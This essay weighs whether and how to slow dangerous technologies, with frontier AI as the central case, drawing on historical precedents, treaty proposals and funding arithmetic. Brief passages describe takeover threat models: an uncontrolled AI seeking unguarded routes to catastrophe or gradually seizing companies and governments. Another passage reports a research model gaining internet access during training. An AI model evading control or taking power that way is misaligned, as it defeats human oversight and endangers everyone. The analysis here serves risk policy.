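Nielsen defends restrictions against Bostrom's early pessimism about them. He argues that people are better off with locks even though a lock won't stop a determined burglar. He thinks opposition to nuclear power probably stopped or delayed some commercially promising designs by making them too expensive to develop, even without an outright ban. His correction is fair, but a single failure may be enough to defeat restrictions on anything that can copy itself.

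### Is it possible to tell which technologies protect us?

Nielsen's main objection is that thoughtful people often disagree about what counts as defensive. A missile shield protects a country's cities, but it could make the country more willing to strike first because it would fear retaliation less. Nuclear-armed submarines can destroy cities, but they deter attacks. Even a vaccine could help an aggressor who withheld it from the other side. Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly beneficial overall, but he worries that funders will use the "defensive" label too easily and pay for work that makes things worse.

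People have misjudged the military effects of inventions and research before. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used his work to build a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that unreliable foresight is still better than none. For example, it is fairly obvious that solar power is good on the whole and that a long-lasting new poison is bad. He also thinks people disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about its overall consequences. The missile shield is a counterexample, but the claim seems right for DNA screening or outbreak detection.

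Sandbrink and colleagues also reply, in the 2022 abstract of their paper, that the approach can still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread, when people need less foresight because they can see the damage and develop a remedy for it. This reply works for cars and coal, but it is much less reassuring for mirror life or superintelligence, where the first serious accident might leave nobody able to develop a remedy. For those technologies people have to rely on early judgement, which is where Nielsen's objection is strongest. Nielsen advises getting independent assessments from people with different views and repeating them regularly, which would help but wouldn't remove the problem.

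### Why AI is a difficult case

AI could reduce some dangers and worsen others. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to advance, because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many people would now describe work on superintelligence that way, and wonders whether opinion changed mainly because people started talking less about nanotechnology and more about AI. Yet he finds it increasingly plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop defences. He also points out that superintelligence could increase the danger if it helped attackers more than defenders.

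Sandberg acknowledges that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. One response is to slow several dangerous technologies together. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese suggests delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while funding AI safety and biosafety, so that waiting for safer AI doesn't leave the world exposed to other dangers, but admits that the necessary coordination may not be achievable.

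Another response is to advance alignment and outbreak detection while holding back the most dangerous AI capabilities. In 1955 John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to build the atomic bomb, doubted that anyone could separate useful technologies from harmful ones for long. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes him as saying that the two are too "intertwined", and that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps half a decade. Language models have the same problem, because the knowledge that helps a student fix a vaccine experiment may help somebody else grow a virus. But half a decade could be very useful, since at the rate McAleese guessed, alignment research would remove about five percentage points of existential risk in that time.

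### Dangers that outside safeguards don't cover

Screening DNA orders works against a person who needs DNA and has few other ways to cause a catastrophe. But in a loss of control, an AI system pursues aims that people don't want and can no longer correct, and a sufficiently capable system could look for a route that nobody had guarded.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology for this reason. The defences would have to work in every relevant domain, which it calls "a very strong requirement", though they might still prevent some disasters. Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a defence that works 90% of the time. An attacker who can try only one route has a 10% chance of succeeding, while a system that can try all five has a 41% chance. Adding a good defence against a sixth route would not reduce the risk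 from these five. Some routes may also involve no weapon. For example, an AI could permanently disempower humanity by gradually taking over companies and governments.

Some of the safeguards in the biology survey also depend on control over AI. Measures meant to stop users from tricking a model into giving forbidden help are designed for cases where the user is the threat and the model, or the company running it, can be trusted. If the model is the threat, those measures may fail at the same time as the other safeguards.

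The 2022 tournament's experts implied that one human-caused epidemic in 21 would end humanity. If so, preventing the AI capability that enables such epidemics would reduce extinction risk by about 0.045 percentage points a year without safeguards, and by about 0.005 points with them. The second figure is about 1/200 of McAleese's guess for a year of alignment research. AI-enabled epidemics would provide most of the existential-risk case for slowing frontier AI only if biology were far more dangerous than these experts thought, or the safeguards far worse.

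Alignment research is also a kind of guarding, since it changes the AI itself. Sandberg considers it the most plausible way to avoid disaster, because he doesn't expect people to give up something as desirable as AI, and he thinks shaping a system's motivations is more feasible than confining an unruly one. If more money and more researchers can greatly speed up this work, funding it could replace a slowdown. But if researchers mostly need time to try methods, find out how they fail and try again, extra funding won't be enough, and slowing AI would give them that time.

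## Which dangerous technologies have been slowed, and does AI resemble them?

More time would help alignment researchers only if somebody could slow AI. People have tried to slow other dangerous technologies, and the results of those attempts are the best evidence about *p*, the amount by which an effort raises the chance of delay.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared that *E. coli*, a gut bacterium most of these laboratories used, might pick up genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance and infect people. On 26 July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to stop until an international conference could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'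 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. Most of them agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules, which the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, such as airlocks, or bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The rules bound only institutions with NIH money, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies followed them voluntarily. Within a few years the dangers turned out to be minimal, and officials relaxed many of the rules.

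So the pause lasted seven months, or two years if we count until the rules were issued. It was also narrower than its reputation. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that the letter asked scientists to defer only two types of experiment and the conference organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda.

Commercial interest was already growing. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977 a laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. Yi reports that the researchers kept working with the results after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. Scientists had kept to the pause when they had little money to lose by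 waiting, but the rules came under strain once laboratories were competing.

### Pathogen research in the United States

In October 2014 the White House stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until December 2017. It affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025).

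The review system that replaced the pause examined only four projects before 2025. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, reports in *Research Reviews* that two were bird flu projects the pause had interrupted. Their funding resumed in 2019 with new conditions. Reviewers rejected the risky parts of the other two.

Perhaps the number was only four because researchers proposed little dangerous work, or perhaps because the definition missed a lot of it. The NIH concluded that research on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside both the pause and the review rules, but critics still dispute that.

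A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The same order suspended funding for work that might count as dangerous. The ban of July 2026 followed. The suspension continues until agencies issue guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new reviews.

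These rules can also stop the wrong work. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In the same article, Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, says the new policy might be both too lax and too strict.

Control over funding let the U.S. government act quickly, without a treaty or a new law. But enforcement relies heavily on researchers' honesty. Researchers declare whether their own work is covered, and the government lets reviewers audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not covered. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The rules are also easy to reverse, and the government has changed them five times in twelve years.

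### Mirror life

The campaign against mirror life began in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how the international scientific community took up the subject. The 2026 American policy added creating mirror organisms to the research that federal money can't support, but no government had outlawed it by September 2026, according to Huxiu.

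This is fast progress for a danger that few people had heard of two years earlier. But scientists might not be able to create mirror life for another 10 to 30 years (Glickstein, 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*), so the campaign hasn't yet stopped anyone who was able to make it. Wide agreement has also made the campaign's start easier. The synthetic biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Even so, Ireland reports that prevention is proving harder than one might expect. The campaign will face a harder test if a profitable drug programme needs a technique that is one step away from a living mirror cell.

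### Nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the only one of these technologies that powerful governments badly wanted. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, under water and in space, though they kept testing underground. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it haven't, but from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. The largest bomb ever exploded was a Soviet one, in 1961.

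Efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading have done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Between 31 and 38 countries have at least considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has helped through inspections. American promises to defend allies, the threat of sanctions and the high cost of a bomb have also helped.

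None of this stopped the existing nuclear powers from building more weapons. The world's arsenals kept growing, to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, long after restraint had begun to limit the number of countries that had them.

### How much do the successes prove?

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, has a long list of restrained technologies that includes human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear energy and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. In 1973 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about a fifth. Many of these restraints needed no treaty. People still disagree about whether some did more harm than good.

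Anyone who searches for restrained technologies will find some, however, and a list of successes doesn't show how often restraint fails. A fair success rate would need a list of every serious attempt, including forgotten ones. Successes can also be undercounted, because a rejected proposal may survive only in an archive, while weapons that exist are hard to overlook. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and few people remember the proposal because the bomb was never built.

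It is also hard to know what would have happened without the restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive and not very useful, so fear of accidents can't fully explain why we don't have them. Similarly, to use made-up numbers, if 25 countries gave up on nuclear weapons and 15 of them would have lost interest anyway, the efforts to dissuade them stopped ten programmes.

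Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She takes this as evidence that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people think. That seems right, but it also means that a valuable technology can arrive late even when nobody is trying to slow it, so a long delay doesn't prove that restraint worked.

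The record refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can. We can't use it to put a percentage on the chance of slowing AI, which may be quite unlike the technologies on the list.

### Five features

The table compares the cases on five features that plausibly affect how easy a technology is to slow. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Gain-of-function research | Mirror organisms | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
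|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Large, but years away | Small | Almost none | Almost none | Very large already |
| Military value | Unclear | Some | Little | Very high | High |
| Capable actors | A small field of laboratories | Many laboratories | None yet | Nine states, and others that could | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Controllable inputs | Few | Pathogen samples, synthetic DNA | Specialised mirror molecules | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Advanced chips |
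| Ease of verification | Low | Low | Low | High for large tests, fair for materials | Fair for large data centres, low for research |

Frontier AI has the worst combination in the first two rows, because companies already sell it and armies also want it. No technology in the table was held back under both conditions. Nuclear weapons had great military value, but nobody sold them to the public, and recombinant DNA became very profitable only after the pause ended. Nuclear power comes closest on commercial value, but regulators made it expensive in some countries while others went on building it.

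AI is easier to slow by the measures in the next two rows. The biological cases had few inputs that anyone could control, whereas frontier AI needs expensive chips from a handful of suppliers.

Verification matters most when the parties distrust each other. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons and has 188 member states, but nobody inspects them. Imperiale and Casadevall call the convention a remarkable achievement because no state has been documented attacking another with biological weapons in 50 years. Javorsky's *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* recommends it as a model for AI because rival superpowers agreed that an arms race served neither of them.

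But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. A secret stockpile may do no harm if nobody uses it, but a secret superintelligence might be catastrophic even if its owners never meant to use it as a weapon. A treaty that tolerated similar cheating on AI could therefore fail completely.

### Why the number of actors matters

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. One of his examples is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large industrial effort, but physicists didn't know this until they had done the science. If anyone had been able to make one in a kitchen, a few murderous people could have destroyed city after city.

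Suppose, as another made-up figure, that each capable actor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With nine independent actors, the yearly risk is about 0.09%. With a thousand it is about 10%, and with 100,000 a catastrophe within the year is practically certain. Diplomats can't negotiate with 100,000 strangers the way they can with nine governments. Bostrom therefore thinks that a world with easy nukes could survive only with extremely effective policing, possibly including surveillance of everyone. Such policing would bring its own dangers, and he doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball.

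A technology can also be dangerous when only a few actors control it. Bostrom describes another kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful governments each have a strong incentive to do something devastating, for example because whoever strikes first wins. Frontier AI now looks more like this case, since only a few companies can build the best systems and each fears losing to the others. If training became cheap, or if developers published the weights of very dangerous models, AI would start to resemble the easy nukes as well. A slowdown is therefore much easier to arrange before the capability spreads.

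### Chips, fissile material and DNA

Every nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Inspectors treat about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 8 of plutonium, as enough for one bomb, and the plants that make these materials are hard to build and fairly hard to hide. Advanced chips are similar in some ways. They are expensive, a frontier training run needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. Synthetic DNA is much harder to control, because it is cheap, many companies sell it, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines to make their own.

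Chips differ from uranium in two ways. Each new bomb needs its own uranium, but people can copy a trained model and run it on far fewer chips than the training took. The number of chips needed to train a model with a given capability also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium in a bomb has not fallen at a comparable rate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that trend continues, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 400 in five years and 15 in eight.

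Controls on chips therefore slow AI only for a limited period unless governments also restrict research on algorithms. That research is harder to observe, and restricting it would be much more intrusive. Grace mentions a small precedent from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged to withhold from publication nuclear results that might help Germany. But they were hiding discoveries from an enemy, while a ban on AI research would have to stop people from making them.

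### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies have now tried brief pauses. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It used this pause to improve containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

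Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, so it resembles the recombinant DNA pause more than OpenAI's stop did.

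The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't stopped. A pause by one company does very little to delay AI in general, but this one might still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer or if other companies follow.

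Biologists in 1974 also had rivals, but they all stopped together. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, says AI companies face a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Competition law makes that problem harder to solve. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the U.S. government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

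The U.S. government can restrict AI models without the companies' agreement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the new testing arrangements disclaims any licensing requirement. These events show that a government can quickly remove a commercially valuable model from the market, but not that it can slow development, because a company can keep training models it isn't allowed to sell.

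People usually cite China as the reason for not going further. President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Chinese companies also publish the weights of strong models, and American firms including Airbnb and DoorDash use them (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). If Washington restricted only American models, some customers would switch to Chinese ones.

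### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else might catch up after a couple of years. They therefore propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would eventually cover every country and could last for decades.

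The draft would make it illegal to train a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the upper limit.

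Governments would also have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips will soon outnumber these, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If governments tracked 99% of ten million chips, 100,000 would still be untracked.

The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers, which might be feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The treaty would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars and allow people to keep using existing AI. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, unspecified action to disrupt their projects. That action could bring back the danger of war over data centres.

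Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. They also say that governments need to act before anyone trains a system that is dangerous just to run, since controlling the use of existing models would take much more invasive measures. Delay also weakens the plan because chips spread, algorithms improve, and governments may build secret data centres.

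### Harder or easier than the precedents?

The argument that AI is harder to slow rests mainly on money and rivalry. The biologists of 1974 gave up a few months of experiments, while stopping frontier AI would cost companies and investors enormous sums and leave both superpowers worried about a military disadvantage. Researchers can work from anywhere, and a stolen model is easier to move across a border than a centrifuge. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require those leading its development to stop.

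That last difference can also make AI easier to slow. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so no government would have to give one up, and each could stop fearing that a rival was about to get one. Governments would need the cooperation of only a few chip makers and AI companies at first, and the heads of some of those companies already say they want to go slower. Users could keep the AI they have. Mirror life is a precedent for stopping something before anybody has it, though it lacks the profits that make AI so hard to stop.

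A long halt to all frontier research looks considerably harder to achieve than anything in the historical record. A limit on the largest training runs looks more achievable, and it resembles the nuclear test bans, which restricted a large, detectable activity without requiring anyone to disarm. Such a limit would still need China's agreement, and it would work less well each year as smaller clusters became able to train equally capable models. Two or three years of real delay under such a limit would be several hundred times as long as the delay the AI Futures Project credits to Anthropic's pause.

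## Where would the next unit of effort reduce risk most?

A limit on the largest training runs might buy two or three years, but the money and people needed to campaign for it could go to vaccines, nuclear diplomacy or AI safety research instead. Charitable funders often approach such choices by asking how big a problem is (importance), how readily it yields to effort (tractability) and how little other people are doing about it (neglectedness). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this framework around 2013. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave tractability a mathematical meaning, and the three factors now have exact definitions:

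- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply them, the share solved and the proportional increase cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Spending the next dollar on a large risk can therefore be a poor use of it because donors already spend a lot there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one technology carries a 10% risk and donors spend $1 billion a year on it, while another carries a 0.5% risk and gets $10 million a year. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending removes 0.05% of either risk. An extra $1 million is a 0.1% increase for the first technology and a 10% increase for the second. It lowers the first risk by 5 in a million and the second by 25 in a million, even though the first is twenty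 times as large.

### Logarithmic returns

That example assumed that each extra dollar in a field does as much as the last. Usually it does less, because people solve the easy problems first. A common assumption is that each doubling of spending achieves the same amount. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that if nobody knows whether a problem will cost $1 million or $1 billion to solve, it is reasonable to think that each doubling of the budget is about equally likely to be the one that solves it. The paper extends this to whole fields with many different problems, and cites data on drug approvals and industrial costs that roughly fit.

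Suppose that donors spend *S* on a risk *R*, and that each doubling removes a fraction *k* of it. Raising spending from *S* to *S*′ then removes

*k* × *R* × log₂(*S*′ ÷ *S*)

Differentiating with respect to *S*′ and setting *S*′ equal to *S* gives the effect of the next dollar:

risk removed by the next dollar ≈ *kR* ÷ (*S* ln 2)

Here ln 2 is about 0.69. If *k* is the same for every risk, the next dollar is best spent where *R* ÷ *S* is highest.

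### What donors spend

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

Biosecurity philanthropy is also around $1 billion a year, but 80,000 Hours says only a small fraction goes to preventing pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe. If that fraction is a twentieth, which is a guess, it comes to about $50 million a year.

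Nuclear work gets much less money. Yearly philanthropic funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. Four other funders have since started a joint fund, but its initial budget is only about $5 million a year, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

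These figures leave out government spending, which funds most disease surveillance and arms inspections, and the safety work that AI companies do themselves. They show what donors neglect, but governments or companies may already be working on it.

### The ranking

The table combines this spending with the 2022 tournament's risk estimates for the period to 2100. It sets *k* at 1% for all three risks, which is a guess. Each entry shows how much risk an extra $1 million a year would remove, in chances per million.

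| Risk | Yearly spending | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1 billion | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | $50 million | 2.3 | 8.7 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | $27.2 million | 21 | 42 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

Nuclear weapons rank first in every column, though they tie with pathogens on the experts' extinction estimates. The order for global catastrophes is the same with superforecasters' estimates as with experts'. For extinction, the superforecasters' figures put AI ahead of pathogens, while the experts' figures put AI well behind them.

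AI scores low here because donors already spend about 37 times as much on it as on nuclear weapons. In 2017 they spent $9 million on AI and $72.9 million on nuclear work. At those spending levels, with the same risk estimates and the same *k*, the figures in the superforecasters' catastrophe column would have been 34 for AI and 8 for nuclear weapons. The case that AI is neglected was therefore much stronger a decade ago, and it may soon weaken further. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion and that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. If AI safety spending rose to $5 billion a year, every AI figure in the table would fall by four-fifths.

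The results for pathogens depend on which spending we count. There is a case for counting the full $1 billion, since vaccines and outbreak detection also work against engineered viruses. Pathogens would then rank below AI in every column. There is a similar choice for AI, because only part of the $1 billion goes to slowing it. Anyone who divides by that part alone should also count only the risk that slowing could remove.

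The guess about *k* matters at least as much. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies by up to a factor of 100 across most problems, which is more than the largest gap between AI and nuclear weapons in the table. Suppose doubling the budget removes 5% of the risk from AI, 3% of the risk from pathogens and only 0.5% of the risk from nuclear weapons. These are guesses, based on AI being a young field, engineers knowing what many of the defences against pathogens would look like, and donors having little influence over the few people who control nuclear weapons.

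| Risk | Guess for *k* | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1.5 | 8.7 | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 6.9 | 26 | 0.09 | 8.7 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 11 | 21 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

Now each of the three ranks first in at least one column, and switching between superforecasters and experts changes which one ranks first for both outcomes. These guesses aren't obviously worse than the equal ones, so I wouldn't put much weight on either ranking.

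### Why campaigns to slow AI may not fit the formula

Logarithmic returns make the earliest dollars the most valuable. A campaign for a law or a treaty can work the other way round, because a bill with 45 votes out of 100 delays nothing. Suppose the chance of success *p* follows an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*S* − *S*\*)/*w*))

Here *S*\* is the budget that gives even odds, and *w* measures how gradual the threshold is. The next dollar raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *w*, which is about 25 times as much at even odds as at 1%. In this model, a small, neglected campaign is a bad place for a small donation, unless that donation attracts others. The threshold can also move. An AI accident might make politicians willing to pass in a month what they had refused for years, and a campaign that had looked useless would then succeed if it had a workable bill ready.

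Cotton-Barratt includes lobbying among the activities with logarithmic returns, but he has in mind a range of related policy changes. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption for a donor who backs dozens of separate bills, since a little more money will usually get another one passed, but a much less reasonable one for a single treaty between the United States and China.

A treaty also needs both the United States and China to agree. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both sign is one country's chance of signing multiplied by the other's. Raising the American chance from 40% to 80% therefore adds 36 percentage points to the chance of a treaty if China's is 90%, but only 4 points if China's is 10%. Either country could still undo the agreement by defecting after both had signed.

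Opponents can spend money too. In a simple model of a political contest, a campaign's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent. A campaign that spends $10 million against its opponents' $100 million has a 9% chance. Doubling its budget raises that to 17%, but if its opponents also double theirs, the chance stays at 9%.

This has partly happened with AI, but spending by opponents doesn't always keep up. The political committee Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the committee received no new donations in the quarter before the 2026 midterm elections, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of money.

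Backlash is worse than wasted money, because it can make everyone else who wants a slowdown less likely to succeed. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured and, according to Fortune (2025), cited research tracing more than $1 billion of AI-risk funding to a small circle of donors. The administration's attacks continued in 2026, though *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics see them as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants for advocacy that had provoked a political backlash. It is hard to tell how much the administration's attacks changed anyone's vote.

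### Safety research or delay?

Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, and doubling the $1 billion that donors spend on safety would remove 5% of that risk (again, a guess). By the logarithmic formula, another $10 million a year for research removes about 72 in a million of risk. McAleese guessed that a year's delay removes one percentage point, or 10,000 in a million, so spending the $10 million on a campaign reduces risk more if it raises the chance of a year's delay by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If doubling spending removes only 1% of the risk (*k* = 1%), the campaign needs to add only 0.14 points. Nobody knows whether a real campaign would reach either figure, and it would actually need to add somewhat more, because this calculation leaves out backlash and the benefits people lose by waiting.

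The older argument for funding safety research was that so few people worked on it that a modest sum could double their number, while the same sum would barely affect the enormous AI industry. That argument weakens as safety budgets grow. Funding for delay and funding for research also make each other more valuable. If research removes *g* points of risk a year for the *T* years before superintelligence, it removes about *gT* in total. One more year adds *g*, the same as making research faster by a fraction 1/*T*. A year's delay is therefore worth as much as 5% faster research if 20 years are left, and 25% faster research if four are left.

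Money may not make research 25% faster, because the field is short of people. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. As a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

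Nuclear funders, by contrast, seem to have more good applicants than money. Carnegie Corporation reports that the joint fund received nearly 500 applications and funded 12, for a total of $5.44 million. Many of the others may have been weak, but probably more than one in forty was worth funding. The most useful addition might therefore be money for nuclear work and skilled people for AI.

### If advanced AI is close

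Some people see the prospect of very powerful AI arriving soon as a reason to hurry. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and expand, so resources are worth more to them today than in two years. If superintelligence is four years away, a research group that takes two years to become productive has two useful years if funded now, but only one if funded a year from now.

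A slow campaign may still be worth funding, though other people conclude that effort is futile. A treaty campaign that needs six years achieves nothing if superintelligence arrives in four, but few people are certain of the date. Someone who sees a 60% chance that superintelligence will arrive before the campaign can succeed should value the campaign at 40% of what it would otherwise be worth, which may still be a lot. The same person should shift some money towards things that work quickly, such as an agreement among a few companies.

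Short timelines also change the comparison with nuclear weapons and pathogens. Suppose superintelligence arrives in ten years and either causes a catastrophe or ends all the other dangers. Only the next ten years of nuclear and biological risk would then matter, which is roughly an eighth of the risk the tournament's forecasters were asked about. If we cut the nuclear and biological figures to an eighth in the first table, which uses the same *k* for every risk, AI comes first for extinction on both the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. Nuclear weapons still come first for global catastrophes. Much of the case for putting AI first at today's spending therefore depends on superintelligence arriving soon and making later nuclear and biological risk irrelevant, as well as on AI being dangerous.

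### How funders and advisers choose

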